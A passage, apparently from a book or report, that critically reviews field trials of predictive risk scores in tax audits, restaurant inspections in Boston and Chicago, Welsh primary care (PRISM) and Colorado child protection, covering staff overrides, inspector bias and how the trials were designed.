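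Another possible explanation is that inspectors neglected cases they had not chosen. The tax administration's leaders urged them to give all cases equal attention and to follow a set order, but could not enforce this. Lack of time does not fully explain why inspectors left most of the score's cases unopened, because over the three years they started 419 full audits and about 2,070 desk audits that were not in the programme. An inspector who spends 41 days on one firm and 19 on another may also find more at the first because of the extra work.

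Those unplanned desk audits also fit poorly with the expertise explanation. Their adjustment rate was 21 percentage points lower than that of inspectors' planned choices, and so about 13 points lower than that of cases chosen by the score. Some may have been responses to tips or urgent requests. Still, inspectors seem to have judged much better when making their first choices than when adding cases later, and the administration might gain by replacing some of those additions with firms chosen by the score.

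The way the administration assigned desk cases may also have put the score at a disadvantage. Inspectors specialise by sector or area and choose firms they know how to audit, while cases selected by the score went to inspectors at random. An experiment in environmental enforcement in Peru suggests that matching cases to staff matters. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) found that timely completion fell by 5 percentage points when an automated system replaced managers in assigning cases, because managers had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts.

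Expertise and neglect probably both contributed to the gap, but the trial's design cannot show how much each did. A further group of desk audits could have separated their effects from the choice of firms. The administration could have taken some firms that one inspector had chosen, assigned them at random to colleagues in the same office, and labelled them "New methods" like the rest. Those colleagues would have been no more attached to these cases than to the ones the score chose, and their expertise would have suited them no better. Any remaining difference in evasion found would have come from the choice of firms.

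## Restaurant hygiene inspections in US cities

In early 2016, Boston gave its restaurant inspectors a single list that mixed their own choices with those of two algorithms, in random order and without showing where each restaurant came from. Inspectors in Senegal, by contrast, could see which desk audits they had not chosen themselves, and they left many of those unstarted. *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024) reports that both algorithms predicted violations much better than the Boston inspectors did, but that the inspectors often overrode them. An earlier draft, *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2019), names the city, and a longer draft, *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022), has the fullest results.

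### Three rankings in one list

Boston had 20 to 30 inspectors, each covering at least one of 22 wards. They were supposed to visit every restaurant twice a year but reached only about 40% of them. For each of four two-week periods between 1 February and 25 March, the city drew up the lists as follows:

1. Each inspector ranked restaurants in the ward in the order they intended to visit them, usually 15 to 21 in all.
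2. The city's data team ranked the ward's restaurants by their average number of violations at past inspections.
3. The team ranked them again with a random forest, which used past inspections and data from the review site Yelp, such as ratings, review text and price range.
4. The team took equal numbers from the top of each ranking, removed duplicates and shuffled the rest.

The city asked inspectors to work down the list in order. It told them that the data team had added restaurants likely to have violations, but not that an algorithm had picked them. Inspectors had just ranked their own choices, so they could probably tell which restaurants had been added. They could not tell which of the two algorithms had picked each one, so the comparison between the algorithms is less open to bias than the comparison with inspectors.

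### What the inspectors found

Boston assigns one point to each minor violation, two to each critical violation, and five to each violation that could directly cause foodborne illness. Inspectors visited 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on their lists. The main analysis in the 2022 draft covers the 674 restaurants that at least one method ranked in its top 20.

| Ranked in the top 20 by | Restaurants | Inspected | Average violation points |
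|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors only | 293 | 171 (58%) | 6.8 |
| Random forest only | 108 | 29 (27%) | 11.8 |
| Average of past violations only | 97 | 28 (29%) | 11.7 |
| Two or three methods | 176 | 52 (30%) | 14.5 |

Restaurants chosen only by an algorithm had over 70% more violation points than those chosen only by inspectors. The difference falls to about 60% if the inspectors' group also includes restaurants that one of the algorithms had picked. In the 2019 draft, which counts a restaurant once for every method that ranked it, the difference is about 50%. All three differences are statistically significant.

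The simple average did almost exactly as well as the random forest, but this result is much less certain. The overrides left only 57 restaurants for the comparison, which illustrates why a trial needs more cases when staff can ignore the model. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 4 points in favour of the average to 4 points in favour of the random forest, and a 4-point difference would be about a third of the violations found. The pilot is good evidence that a city can gain a lot from using a simple average, but it can't show that a better model would add nothing.

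Inspectors were about half as likely to visit a restaurant that only an algorithm had chosen as one that only they had chosen. Nearly every inspector favoured their own choices. Kim and colleagues conclude that the gains in prediction did not result in better decisions, but the table suggests that decisions did improve somewhat. Inspectors found an average of 9.2 points in the 280 visits, compared with about 8 for all visited restaurants on their own lists. If they had visited every group in the table at the same rate, the average would have been about 10.3. By this rough estimate, which assumes that the unvisited restaurants were like the visited ones, overrides eliminated about half of the improvement possible with the mixed lists. All inspectors worked with the new lists during the pilot, so there is no direct comparison.

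### Did selective visiting inflate the gain?

Inspectors may have visited only the restaurants they knew to be dirty among those the algorithms chose. The algorithms would then look more accurate than they were.

Glaeser and colleagues tested for this by comparing the ranks of the restaurants that inspectors visited. If inspectors had picked only the riskiest of the algorithms' choices, those restaurants should have stood higher in their rankings than the inspectors' own choices did in theirs. In fact they stood about one place lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. (In the 2019 draft, which used a slightly different sample, they stood about one place higher.)

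This is a weak test, because the researchers also found that rank within the top 20 had almost no relation to the number of violations. Inspectors could have used what they knew about particular restaurants to choose the dirtiest kitchens without choosing the highest-ranked ones.

Selective visiting may have exaggerated the gain, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. If inspectors did not also pick the dirtiest restaurants from their own lists, the 148 algorithm-only restaurants that nobody visited would have to average about 4.9 points for selective visiting to explain the whole gain. That is less than half the average for the algorithm-only restaurants that inspectors did visit. Inspectors who could sort restaurants that well would probably have put dirtier ones on their own lists to begin with.

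Inspectors may also have looked harder at the added restaurants, because the city had told them these were likely to have violations. The rank test cannot detect this, but the city could have checked by sending a second inspector to some of the same restaurants without saying why they were on the list.

### Did overrides serve other goals?

An inspector might have good reasons to skip a restaurant with many likely violations. It could be across town, for example, or another might be long overdue for a visit. Glaeser and colleagues looked for several such reasons:

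- **Travel.** Inspectors most often said that the lists ignored distance. But there was often an unvisited algorithm choice closer than the restaurant they went to next.
- **Overdue visits.** Restaurants that only inspectors chose had gone an average of 181 days without an inspection, compared with 165 for the simple average and 153 for the random forest. Neither difference was statistically significant.
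- **Serious violations.** The algorithms' choices had slightly more violations at all three levels of severity.
- **Popularity.** The number of Yelp reviews, a rough guide to how many customers a restaurant has, did not differ significantly between the lists.

The travel test is less conclusive than it looks, because the nearest of a dozen or more skipped restaurants will usually be close by, even if following the whole list would have meant more driving. The overdue figures also somewhat favour the inspectors, and the pilot was too small to rule out a real difference of a few weeks. According to the abstract of the published version, inspectors did override the algorithms partly to consider other goals, but this did not improve outcomes.

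Inspectors' beliefs about which restaurants are dirty may explain some of the overrides. People involved in the pilot said inspectors expected more violations at chains, seafood restaurants and older businesses. The restaurants that only inspectors chose were 7.3 years old on average, compared with 1.7 years for the random forest's and 3.2 years for the simple average's. Chains made up 10% of the restaurants that only inspectors chose, none of the random forest's and 4% of the simple average's.

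The algorithms may also have targeted some restaurants unfairly. In the 2019 draft, about 54% of the restaurants that each algorithm ranked highly served what the researchers call ethnic cuisine, compared with 32% of the inspectors' choices. Some inspection departments told the researchers that they were sensitive to this kind of targeting. The difference would be justified if these restaurants had more violations, but the past records may instead reflect stricter inspections. Neither draft compares the violations found at these restaurants with those at others on the same list, which would have been a first check.

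### How the result compares with the forecast

The random forest came from a public contest that Boston ran with Yelp and the contest platform DrivenData. *Crowdsourcing City Government* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2016) reports that more than 700 people signed up and 23 submitted final algorithms, competing for $5,000 in prizes. Contestants trained their models on 34,879 past inspections, and the organisers scored the models on 364 inspections from the six weeks after entries closed. The city later piloted the runner-up because it was easier to run than the winner.

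Inspectors found 3,604 violation points in those 364 visits, or 9.9 per restaurant. The organisers estimated that inspectors would have found 50% more in the same number of visits if they had used the winning model to choose restaurants, and 32% more with the runner-up. But the organisers had to estimate what inspectors would have found at restaurants that nobody visited in those six weeks. The pilot replaced some of those estimates with results from real visits.

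The runner-up model's accuracy roughly held up on new cases. Its forecast gain of 32% works out at 13.1 points per restaurant, and the pilot found 11.8 at the restaurants that only this model had chosen, with a 95% interval of roughly 9.6 to 14.1. The percentage gain in the pilot was much larger than forecast, mainly because the comparison group had fewer violations. The inspectors' own choices averaged 6.8 to 7.4 points in the pilot's main comparisons, compared with 9.9 in the contest.

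### What more data can add

Online reviews could improve on past inspections only if they added information that inspectors had not recorded. INFORMS's *Can Online Reviews Replace Health Inspectors?* (2026), a summary of research in New York City, reports that reviews provide information about problems customers can notice, such as pests and spoiled food, but not about many less visible violations. This may be one reason the Yelp data made so little difference in Boston.

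Reviews may be more useful for spotting a sudden change. Bhat, Zhu and Gupta (2026), in *Continuous Risk-Based Scheduling for Food Safety Inspection*, tested a simple score on 7,953 past inspections in Santa Clara County, California. The score is the number of points a restaurant lost at its last inspection, reduced as time passes. The 30% of restaurants with the highest scores accounted for 49% of major violations. Adding each restaurant's longer record of major violations made no measurable difference.

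But the simple score flagged none of eight restaurants that the county later closed for vermin. When the researchers added reviews posted since the last inspection, the system flagged seven of them, along with two of six comparison restaurants that were never shut down. They had tuned the system on the same eight closures, so the result is promising but is not a test on new cases. The two apparent false alarms are also hard to judge, because a restaurant may have cleaned up before an inspector came. Bhat and colleagues therefore call for a trial in which inspectors act on some flags and the agency withholds others.

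### What other departments do

The researchers also interviewed inspection departments in the largest US cities to see whether Boston was unusual. The 2022 draft covers 29 departments serving 37 cities. Of these, 76% were behind on inspections, and seven used data in some form to set priorities. The departments that had tried more sophisticated models, including ones based on Google or Twitter data, had given them up for something simpler.

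Many of the other cities thought they lacked the data or expertise to start, although all had records of past inspections. Boston's result suggests they could have gained from ranking restaurants by those records alone.

Every department let inspectors decide whom to visit first, and over 70% of departments rated this discretion as important or very important. One manager said that restaurants near a baseball stadium need more attention as the season approaches, and that an algorithm might miss this. Others said that discretion reduces burnout. The Boston tests had only partly covered these reasons. In one department that offered algorithmic recommendations, 39% of the 36 inspectors never used them, and few of the rest looked at them every week.

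The published paper extends the interviews to 55 departments, and again all of them gave inspectors considerable authority. The interviews show that overrides are a common problem, but they don't show whether inspectors elsewhere have better reasons for them. Boston kept experimenting with targeting for a few years and then returned to its old system.

### Chicago: predicting the inspector as well as the restaurant

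So far, the number of violations an inspector recorded has served as the measure of how dirty a kitchen was. Data from Chicago show how unreliable this measure can be. The city built a model to decide which of its 15,000 food establishments to inspect first, and began using it in 2015.

According to the City of Chicago's *Food Inspection Forecasting*, inspectors would have found restaurants with critical violations about seven and a half days earlier if they had followed the order of the model's scores. Inspectors made 1,637 visits in their normal order in September and October 2014, and 258 of these found a critical violation. Researchers later sorted the visits by the model's score. The first half of the sorted list contained 69% of the critical violations, compared with 55% in the first half of the original order. No inspector followed the model's order, so this was a temporal validation,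 although the city calls it a pilot on its web page.

The model is a logistic regression with 16 features, six of which identify the group of inspectors for a visit. To protect inspectors' identities, the city had sorted them into six groups by how readily they cited critical violations and named the groups after train lines. The second and third columns below give figures for the training data from *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic, 2019). The last two columns show what would happen if the groups' visits simply took place in the order listed.

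| Inspector group | Visits | Visits with a critical violation | Running share of visits | Running share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purple | 1,174 | 40.6% | 7% | 20% |
| Blue | 2,897 | 26.5% | 24% | 52% |
| Orange | 3,769 | 13.6% | 46% | 73% |
| Green | 4,595 | 9.5% | 73% | 91% |
| Yellow | 2,762 | 5.8% | 89% | 98% |
| Brown | 1,878 | 2.4% | 100% | 100% |

Sorting by inspector group alone, with no information about the restaurants, would put about 76% of the critical violations in the first half of the visits, compared with the 69% the model achieved on later records. The comparison favors the groups because the city formed them from these same records. Still, information about the inspector could account for most or all of the model's apparent gain.

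The model's coefficients show the same imbalance. A visit from the purple group instead of the brown group multiplies a restaurant's odds of a critical violation by about 17, while having both a critical and a serious violation at the last inspection only doubles them.

There is strong evidence that most of this difference comes from the inspectors rather than from some of them covering dirtier restaurants. *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections* (Singh, Shah and colleagues, 2021) looked at restaurants that more than one group of inspectors had visited. At these, the purple group found critical violations in 40% of visits and the brown group in 2.5%. Purple inspectors often found a violation after a brown inspector had found none, and the reverse was rare. Stanford Law School reports that in a randomised trial in Seattle and King County, food inspectors were inconsistent even when they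 saw identical conditions.

An inspector with a low citation rate may be missing problems, or may be helping owners fix faults on the spot instead of citing them. Either way, a model that predicts citations scores better if it accounts for which inspector is visiting, but that doesn't help find dangerous kitchens sooner.

Much of the gain would also have been impossible to achieve. The simulation moved the purple group's visits to the start of the two months but kept the same inspectors on them, so those inspectors would have had to do most of their work in the first weeks and then sit idle. If the city had given the visits to other inspectors, many of the violations would probably have gone uncited.

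Kannan and colleagues describe the feature as the group that last inspected the restaurant, but the city lists it as the inspector assigned. The city's description fits the results better. In the 2014 test, 43 of the 99 restaurants in the purple group (43%) had a critical violation, close to that group's usual rate. If other inspectors had made those visits, the share would probably have been nearer the average of 16%.

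### Who loses when the inspector counts

Kannan and colleagues object that the score is unfair to restaurants, which have no control over who inspects them. In the 2014 test, the model put all 99 restaurants inspected by the purple group, including those with clean records, among the first 234 visits.

Singh and colleagues looked instead at people living near the restaurants, who benefit when an inspector finds a problem early. Purple inspectors worked mostly in the north and centre of the city, and brown inspectors mostly in other areas, including the southwest and northwest. Under the original schedule, inspectors took about equally long to find critical violations in every region. Under the model's schedule, they took at least 10 days longer than the city average in two of the nine regions. The researchers found only small differences by race and income, though they could measure these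 only through the make-up of each restaurant's neighbourhood.

### Two corrections

Singh and colleagues found that removing the inspector groups and retraining the model reduced the gaps but did not close them, because other features can stand in for the inspector. If strict inspectors happen to work where many restaurants have alcohol licences, for instance, a model without inspector data will overestimate the risk associated with a licence. Three retraining methods designed for fairness, all more elaborate than removing the groups, also left substantial gaps between regions.

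Two changes to how the city uses the original model worked better:

- **Score without the inspector.** The model keeps the inspector groups during training, which helps it separate their strictness from the condition of the restaurants. When it scores new visits, the city sets those features to zero for everyone. The purple group's restaurants still came out somewhat ahead, since their other features differ too.
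- **Sort within each inspector group.** The city scores visits with the full model but reorders them only within each group, so every group makes as many visits each day as before. A strict inspector's restaurants then no longer compete with a lenient inspector's. This nearly eliminated the gaps between groups and greatly reduced those between regions.

In simulation, inspectors find violations later with either correction than with the original model, but part of the original model's apparent speed advantage was not real. Sorting within groups is also easier to put into practice, because it leaves everyone's workload unchanged. Ideally the city would sort each inspector's own list, but outsiders cannot test this with the public data.

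Boston's pilot had a similar safeguard, because each inspector's list contained restaurants from all three rankings in the same ward. A strict inspector would tend to record more violations at all of them, so strictness could distort the comparison only if strict inspectors visited more or fewer of the algorithms' choices than lenient ones did. The researchers saw little variation in how many each inspector visited.

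### No clear result from live use

Chicago had no control group when it began using the model, so Kannan and colleagues compared inspections before and after January 2015. If the model helped inspectors catch problems sooner, complaint inspections should have found fewer violations. Instead, the rates of several critical violations rose in both routine and complaint inspections. Health department staff thought this was because they had changed the inspection programme after feedback from the state. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the model worked. In July 2018 a new food code replaced the old categories of violation, so the outcome the model was trained to predict no longer existed in the same form.

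A field trial could have avoided most of these problems. Each month, the city could have randomly chosen which inspectors received their own list in the model's order and which received it in the usual order. After a year, it could have compared each inspector's results under the two orders, which would have largely removed the effect of differences in strictness between inspectors.

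## Wales: predicting emergency hospital admissions

In South Wales, researchers tested PRISM, a model that estimates each patient's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next year. The health service hoped that doctors would give high-risk patients extra care and so keep them out of hospital. The researchers introduced the model gradually and chose at random which general practices (family doctors' surgeries) would receive it first. This let them compare practices with and without the model, which Chicago could not do because it switched all at once.

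Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues (2018), in *Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care*, report that emergency admissions, emergency department visits and costs all rose instead of falling once practices had PRISM. Their trial followed 230,099 patients at 32 practices from February 2013 to September 2014. The evidence that PRISM caused the rise is weaker than the narrow published confidence intervals imply. Most of the extra cost also came from patients whom the practices were not using PRISM to help.

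### The score and the payment that came with it

The developers built PRISM from the anonymised records of 300,000 people, a tenth of the Welsh population. It uses 37 variables drawn from hospital and general practice records and an index of local deprivation. Each month it gives every patient a score from 0 to 100 and sorts each practice's patients into four groups: the 0.5% with the highest scores, the next 4.5%, the next 15% and the remaining 80%.

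Practices also received two hours of training, a handbook, a help desk and advice from two local general practitioners (GPs). The researchers let each practice decide how to use the scores. Suggestions in the training included home visits, appointments initiated by the practice, and team meetings about individual patients.

At about the same time, the Welsh Government began paying practices to work on avoiding admissions, through the Quality and Outcomes Framework. According to *Implementing emergency admission risk prediction in general practice* (Evans, Dale and colleagues, 2021), a practice had to list the 5% of its patients at increased risk, review a tenth of them, write a care plan for each, and hold at least four meetings a year about them. For an average practice in the trial, with about 7,200 patients, that meant about 36 reviews.

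Practices in the trial received this money throughout, but they did not have to review anyone until they had PRISM. The trial therefore cannot separate the effect of the score from the effect of the paid reviews.

### A staggered start

The researchers used a stepped-wedge design, in which every practice starts as a control and receives the tool at a randomly assigned date. They invited all 77 practices in one health board, and 32 volunteered. They grouped these into 11 clusters of neighbouring practices and drew lots to decide the order in which the clusters received PRISM.

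Every practice in the trial starts without the tool and receives it later. The trial's protocol, *Predictive risk stratification model* (Hutchings, Evans and colleagues, 2013), explains that this avoids discouraging practices by denying them the tool altogether. The drawback is that a general rise in admissions over time can look like an effect of the tool.

Comparing clusters in the same period can separate the two. In this invented example, admissions rise by 5 per period everywhere and the tool adds 2:

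| Admissions per 1,000 patients | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster A | 100 | 107 (with tool) | 112 (with tool) |
| Cluster B | 90 | 95 | 102 (with tool) |

Between periods 1 and 2, cluster A got the tool and rose by 7, while cluster B, which was still waiting for it, rose by 5. The difference of 2 is the tool's effect. Cluster B also rose by an extra 2 when it got the tool in period 3. Comparing the average for periods with the tool (107) with the average for periods without it (95) would overstate the effect as 12.

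Snooks and colleagues used a statistical model that included terms for the season, the long-term trend and the practice. They counted each practice as having PRISM from its planned date, even if training was late. The method works if the underlying trend is the same in every cluster, or if differences between clusters average out, which they may not do with only 11 clusters.

### Did the predictions hold up?

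As planned in the protocol, Snooks and colleagues compared predicted admissions with actual ones for 51,600 patients who had an early score and a long enough period before their practice received PRISM. This was close to a silent run, because doctors could not yet act on the scores.

PRISM's AUC was 0.749, similar to that of other tools for predicting emergency admissions. Before the trial, Hutchings and colleagues had described its performance as comparable to or better than that of a model used in England. PRISM's ranking of patients therefore seems to have held up on new cases, although that description is too vague to rule out a modest decline.

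The probabilities were less reliable. PRISM underestimated risk for people with high scores and overestimated it for those with the lowest. This made little difference to the lists, because practices picked patients by rank. PRISM also ranked patients separately in each practice, which was a larger problem. One practice's top group included a patient with a score of 19, while a patient elsewhere with a score of 60 fell outside the top group.

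Admission rates from before practices had PRISM are more informative than the AUC for judging the short lists they used. Patients in the top 0.5% averaged 3.48 emergency admissions a year, about 22 times the overall average, but they accounted for about 11% of all emergency admissions. The top 5% accounted for about 40%. If the reviews had prevented a fifth of the top 0.5%'s admissions, an unusually good result, total emergency admissions would have fallen by only about 2%.

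The trial paper gives accuracy for patients as a whole but does not compare richer and poorer areas or men and women, so it does not show whether the model is fair to these groups.

### What happened to admissions

The table shows emergency admissions per patient per year. The last two columns give the adjusted effect of PRISM, first in admissions and then on the logarithmic scale used in the main analysis.

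| Patients by score | Without PRISM | With PRISM | Effect in admissions | Effect on log scale (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.5% | 3.48 | 3.30 | −0.063 | +0.110 (0.040 to 0.179) |
| Next 4.5% | 1.07 | 1.05 | −0.035 | +0.061 (0.045 to 0.076) |
| Next 15% | 0.29 | 0.37 | +0.053 | +0.026 (0.021 to 0.031) |
| Bottom 80% | 0.06 | 0.07 | +0.002 | +0.006 (0.005 to 0.007) |
| All patients | 0.16 | 0.17 | +0.005 | +0.011 (0.010 to 0.013) |

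In the two highest-risk groups, admissions fell slightly when measured as raw counts but rose on the log scale. That increase was largest among the people PRISM was meant to help.

The researchers used logarithms because a few patients with many admissions can dominate an average. They replaced each patient's yearly rate, y, with ln(1 + y). On this scale, going from no admissions to one counts about seven times as much as going from nine to ten. Suppose four patients have 0, 0, 2 and 10 admissions in one year and 1, 1, 2 and 7 in the next. The average number of admissions falls from 3 to 2.75, but the average of ln(1 + y) rises from 0.87 to 1.14.

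Similarly, in Wales, more of the high-risk patients may have gone into hospital at least once while the most frequent users went in less often. Either change could matter to patients, but the relevant measure for a hospital that needs to free up beds is the number of admissions.

The average on the log scale also depends on how long each patient is observed. If three patients each have one admission in a year, that average is 0.69. Over four months, we would expect only one of them to be admitted. That patient's yearly rate would be 3, the others' would be 0, and the average on the log scale would be 0.46. Some practices had only about four months without PRISM, and some had up to 16 months with it. Snooks and colleagues adjusted for the length of each phase, but their result depends on how well that adjustment worked.

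### How large was the rise?

The published summary gives increases of 1% for emergency admissions, 3% for emergency department visits and 3% for time in hospital. It labels these percentages untransformed, but they match the effects on the log scale, where a rise of 0.011 means that 1 plus the count rose by about 1.1%. In the untransformed counts, emergency admissions rose by about 3% (0.005 on a base of 0.16) and emergency department visits by a little under 2%, while days in hospital fell by about 1%.

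The paper gives no intervals for these plain counts, but its standard deviations allow a rough estimate. For all patients, the 95% interval runs from 0.007 fewer admissions a year to 0.017 more, or from a fall of about 4% to a rise of about 10%. For the top 0.5%, it runs from about 1.2 fewer admissions to 1.1 more, so the trial could have missed a fall of a third. (These estimates treat the two phases as separate groups of people. The true intervals may be narrower because most patients were in both.)

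The very narrow intervals on the log scale may also overstate the precision of the results. The researchers randomised the 230,000 people in 11 clusters rather than individually. Their model allowed for lasting differences between practices, but apparently not for practices changing differently over time. If one hospital had started admitting more patients for short stays, for example, the change would have affected thousands of people in nearby clusters together, but the model would have treated each person as separate evidence.

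Taken together, the results make a large fall in total admissions unlikely. They are much weaker evidence that PRISM caused a rise.

### Costs and patients' health

PRISM itself cost £25,350 in the first year, or 11 pence per patient, and nearly half of that was staff time. The £76 increase is in the cost of patients' care, with a 95% interval of £46 to £106. The researchers calculated this effect in pounds, so it avoids the problems with the log scale. But the simple difference between the two phases was only £13, and the rest comes from the adjustments for time trends and patients' characteristics.

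The rise is also hard to trace to the services PRISM might have affected. Snooks and colleagues cite figures for England that imply an average cost of about £2,400 per emergency admission, so 0.005 extra admissions per patient would cost about £12. The adjusted increases in outpatient visits, emergency department visits and days with GP activity add up to 0.18 per patient. Even at a generous £200 each, they would cost £36. Much of the remaining £28 would have to come from planned hospital stays, which the cost figure includes but PRISM was not designed to change.

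The researchers also sent questionnaires to a sample of patients and received 2,362 replies. Satisfaction was slightly lower with PRISM, and an overall measure of quality of life was unchanged. Physical health appeared to improve, especially among people at high risk, but this result looks doubtful. Someone may have reversed the physical scale by mistake, in which case physical health declined. Higher scores normally mean better health, yet the patients least likely to need hospital averaged 34 to 37 on the physical scale, and those most likely to need it averaged 42 to 46. Mental health scores showed the expected pattern.

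Death rates did not differ between the phases.

### A list printed for a payment scheme

Only 58 staff registered to use PRISM, fewer than two per practice. They logged in 260 times in all, about eight times per practice. Logins understate use, because most practices printed a list and worked from that, mainly to meet the payment scheme's requirements.

Evans and colleagues interviewed 18 GPs and four practice managers at 18 of the practices, three to six months after they received PRISM, and spoke to most of them again towards the end of the trial. In focus groups before the trial, some staff had called the tool a "golden goose". By the second interview, only two practices had kept using it after submitting their reports for payment. One GP said their practice wanted only what it needed for "the piece of work that we were gonna get judged on".

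Doctors recognised most of the names on their PRISM lists and already thought of those patients as high-risk. They did not reject the scores, and an unexpected name could make them look again at someone they had not been worried about. PRISM was separate from the practices' own records, and one GP was disappointed at having to work out by hand why 53 patients were on the list.

More than half of those interviewed said pressure on GPs' time or a shortage of GPs had limited their use of PRISM. When the payment deadline was close, some practices divided the list among the partners instead of discussing it together. Everyone interviewed found it hard to plan care ahead when daily demand already filled their time.

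Doctors had little to offer high-risk patients, and most changes to care were small, such as an extra review, a home visit or a change of medication. One practice prepared packs of emergency drugs for weekends, and a few set up an on-screen alert so that receptionists would give high-risk patients early appointments. Doctors had few community services to refer people to, and one reported almost no response from district nurses. The health service had planned to give practices more access to community teams during the trial, but this did not happen.

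Some doctors thought the scheme targeted the wrong people. They said patients at highest risk were already getting all the help available, whereas those at medium risk might still avoid getting worse. Johnson County faced the same problem in choosing whom to contact, and the Welsh trial did not test this either, because few practices used PRISM for patients at medium risk.

### What could explain the rise

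Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues (2018) say in the plain-language summary of their full trial report, *Predictive risk stratification model*, that the result surprised them. They suspect that PRISM and the payments drew doctors' attention to unmet needs and made them readier to send people to hospital. One GP told Evans and colleagues that this had happened when the practice called patients in to write care plans and then admitted some of them because they looked unwell. Some of these admissions may have been good care, in which case it would be a mistake to count every admission as a failure.

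This probably happened, but it is unlikely to account for much of the rise. The raw number of admissions did not increase among the highest-risk 5% of patients, the group from which practices were supposed to choose patients to review. Most of the extra admissions came from the next 15%. Nearly 90% of the increase in costs also came from the lower-risk 95% of patients.

The records also do not show the extra attention that GPs remembered giving. Among the 0.5% of patients with the highest predicted risk, days with GP activity fell from 79 a year to 67, and the adjusted effect was a fall of about eight days. The reviews covered a few dozen patients, which may have been too few to affect the totals, or practices may have recorded the reviews differently.

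Doctors also had limited scope to raise admissions. One GP thought the practice itself sent at most about one patient a week to hospital. The plain count implies about 36 extra emergency admissions per practice per year. If that GP's practice was typical, doctors would have had to increase their own referrals by about two-thirds to account for these, and nobody interviewed noticed an increase that large.

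Evans and colleagues suggest that reviewing high-risk patients may have left GPs with less time for everyone else. That would explain why the rise occurred among people not on the lists. But GP activity for lower-risk patients went up slightly, and 36 reviews are a small part of a practice's work.

A simpler explanation for much of the rise is a time trend that the adjustment did not fully remove. The researchers followed a fixed set of patients, grouped by their scores at the start. Over the next year and a half, some of the healthier patients would fall ill, while many in the top groups would recover from the bad spell that had raised their scores. Admissions should therefore rise in the lower groups and fall in the higher ones, and the unadjusted counts show this pattern. Comparing clusters over the same period should remove the trend, but with only 11 clusters it may have removed just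 part of it.

The weak follow-up care can explain why PRISM did not help, but not why admissions would rise. The use of volunteer practices can't explain a rise either, because each cluster served as its own control. Using volunteers mainly affects how far the result applies elsewhere. Practices that had not volunteered would probably have used PRISM even less.

The effect of the payment scheme is the hardest to separate from that of the score. To isolate the score's effect, the researchers could have paid the waiting practices to do the same reviews, with doctors choosing the patients themselves. Since doctors already knew most of the people on their lists, choosing patients with or without the score might have led to much the same reviews.

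### Policy ahead of the evidence

While the Welsh trial was under way, NHS England committed £480 million to a similar scheme from 2014 to 2017. More than 95% of practices took part, most of them using risk models to choose patients. Snooks and colleagues report that a planned national evaluation never took place.

One smaller study compared areas before and after they introduced a programme that met the English scheme's requirements, and found no benefit to patients. Another smaller study looked at "virtual wards", in which a team provides hospital-style care at home to people at high risk, and found no fall in emergency admissions. Stokes and colleagues reviewed 36 programmes that coordinated care for at-risk patients. Most of the programmes had not used a model to select patients. The review found no effect on the use of services and a small improvement in satisfaction.

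These results suggest that the Welsh programme would have failed even with a more accurate model, because extra care of this kind has rarely reduced admissions, regardless of how patients were chosen. Snooks and colleagues recommend that policymakers consider other approaches, such as shortening hospital stays while preventing readmissions. Models of this kind were still available to practices across much of the UK in 2021, when Evans and colleagues published their interviews.

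## Child protection in a US county: showing the score for some families only

The Welsh trial gave the risk score to whole practices at once, while in a Colorado trial software decided at random, for each family, whether child protection workers would see a score. Grimon and Mills (2025) report in *Better Together?* that children whose scores were shown to workers went on to have fewer hospital visits for injuries and other possible signs of maltreatment. The same workers handled both groups, so this is the most direct test so far of whether a score itself helps anyone. But the main result is barely statistically significant, and the estimated fall in injuries has shrunk as the researchers revised the paper.

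### A decision made in minutes

The county, one of Colorado's largest, takes reports of suspected abuse or neglect through a hotline. About three-quarters come from people legally required to report, such as school staff, police officers and doctors. Each weekday morning, three or four teams of about five social workers review the new reports, called referrals. A team hears the allegation, looks up the family's history and decides unanimously whether to send an investigator. Nearly three-quarters of these decisions take less than 15 minutes.

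Teams send an investigator in about 30% of cases. Some of the other families get an offer of voluntary help, but many never learn that anyone reported them. If a team misses a child in danger, the abuse may continue, while a needless investigation can be intrusive and traumatic for the family.

The Centre for Social Data Analytics, a research group at Auckland University of Technology, built the risk model. The model is a logistic regression trained on about 500,000 records of reported children from 2010 to 2014. It estimates the probability that the agency will remove a child from home and place them in foster care within two years, and converts that probability to a score from 1 to 20. A score of 1 means a probability below 0.5%, a score of 15 means 14%, and a score of 20 means 48%.

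Most of the model's predictive power comes from the family's earlier contact with the agency. The model does not use race, ethnicity or any information about the current allegation. A child could therefore get a low score despite a first report of sexual abuse in the family, which the agency is legally required to investigate. Another child could get a high score because of old reports, even if the new one describes nothing that counts as abuse or neglect.

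### Randomising access to the score

The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and worked as follows:

1. When a family first appeared in the trial, the software randomly assigned the mother to the score group or the control group. Her children received the same assignment.
2. After the team had heard the allegation, a worker looked up the referral in the tool. For the score group, the tool showed each child's score and highlighted the highest. For the control group, it showed none.
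3. The team discussed the case and made its decision.
4. If someone reported the family again, its assignment stayed the same.

The fourth step matters, as it did in Johnson County, because the average child had 2.2 referrals during the trial. If the software had randomly assigned families again at each referral, with even odds, a family with three referrals would have had a 7 in 8 chance of being in the score group at least once.

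Managers encouraged teams to check the score but did not require it. Workers recorded the score for at least 73% of the children who had one available, and they may have looked at other scores without recording them. The results are intention-to-treat effects, so they measure the effect of making the score available.

The analysis covers 4,681 children from 2,832 referrals. It counts each child separately, but siblings on the same referral share one decision, so there are far fewer independent decisions than children. The researchers adjusted their standard errors for this.

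### Why the outcome came from hospitals

The model predicts removal into foster care, which is the agency's own decision. If a high score led workers to investigate a family and then remove a child, the removal would make the prediction look correct whether or not the child had been in danger. A fall in removals would be just as hard to interpret, because removals would also fall if the agency overlooked children who needed protection.

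Hospital records provide a measure from outside the agency. They also cover children whom no investigator visited, which avoids the selective labels problem that affected the tax audits and restaurant inspections. Grimon and Mills linked the children to hospital records from across Colorado and counted visits of six kinds that earlier research associates with maltreatment. They put the six counts on a common scale and averaged them into a "harm index", measured in standard deviations of the control group.

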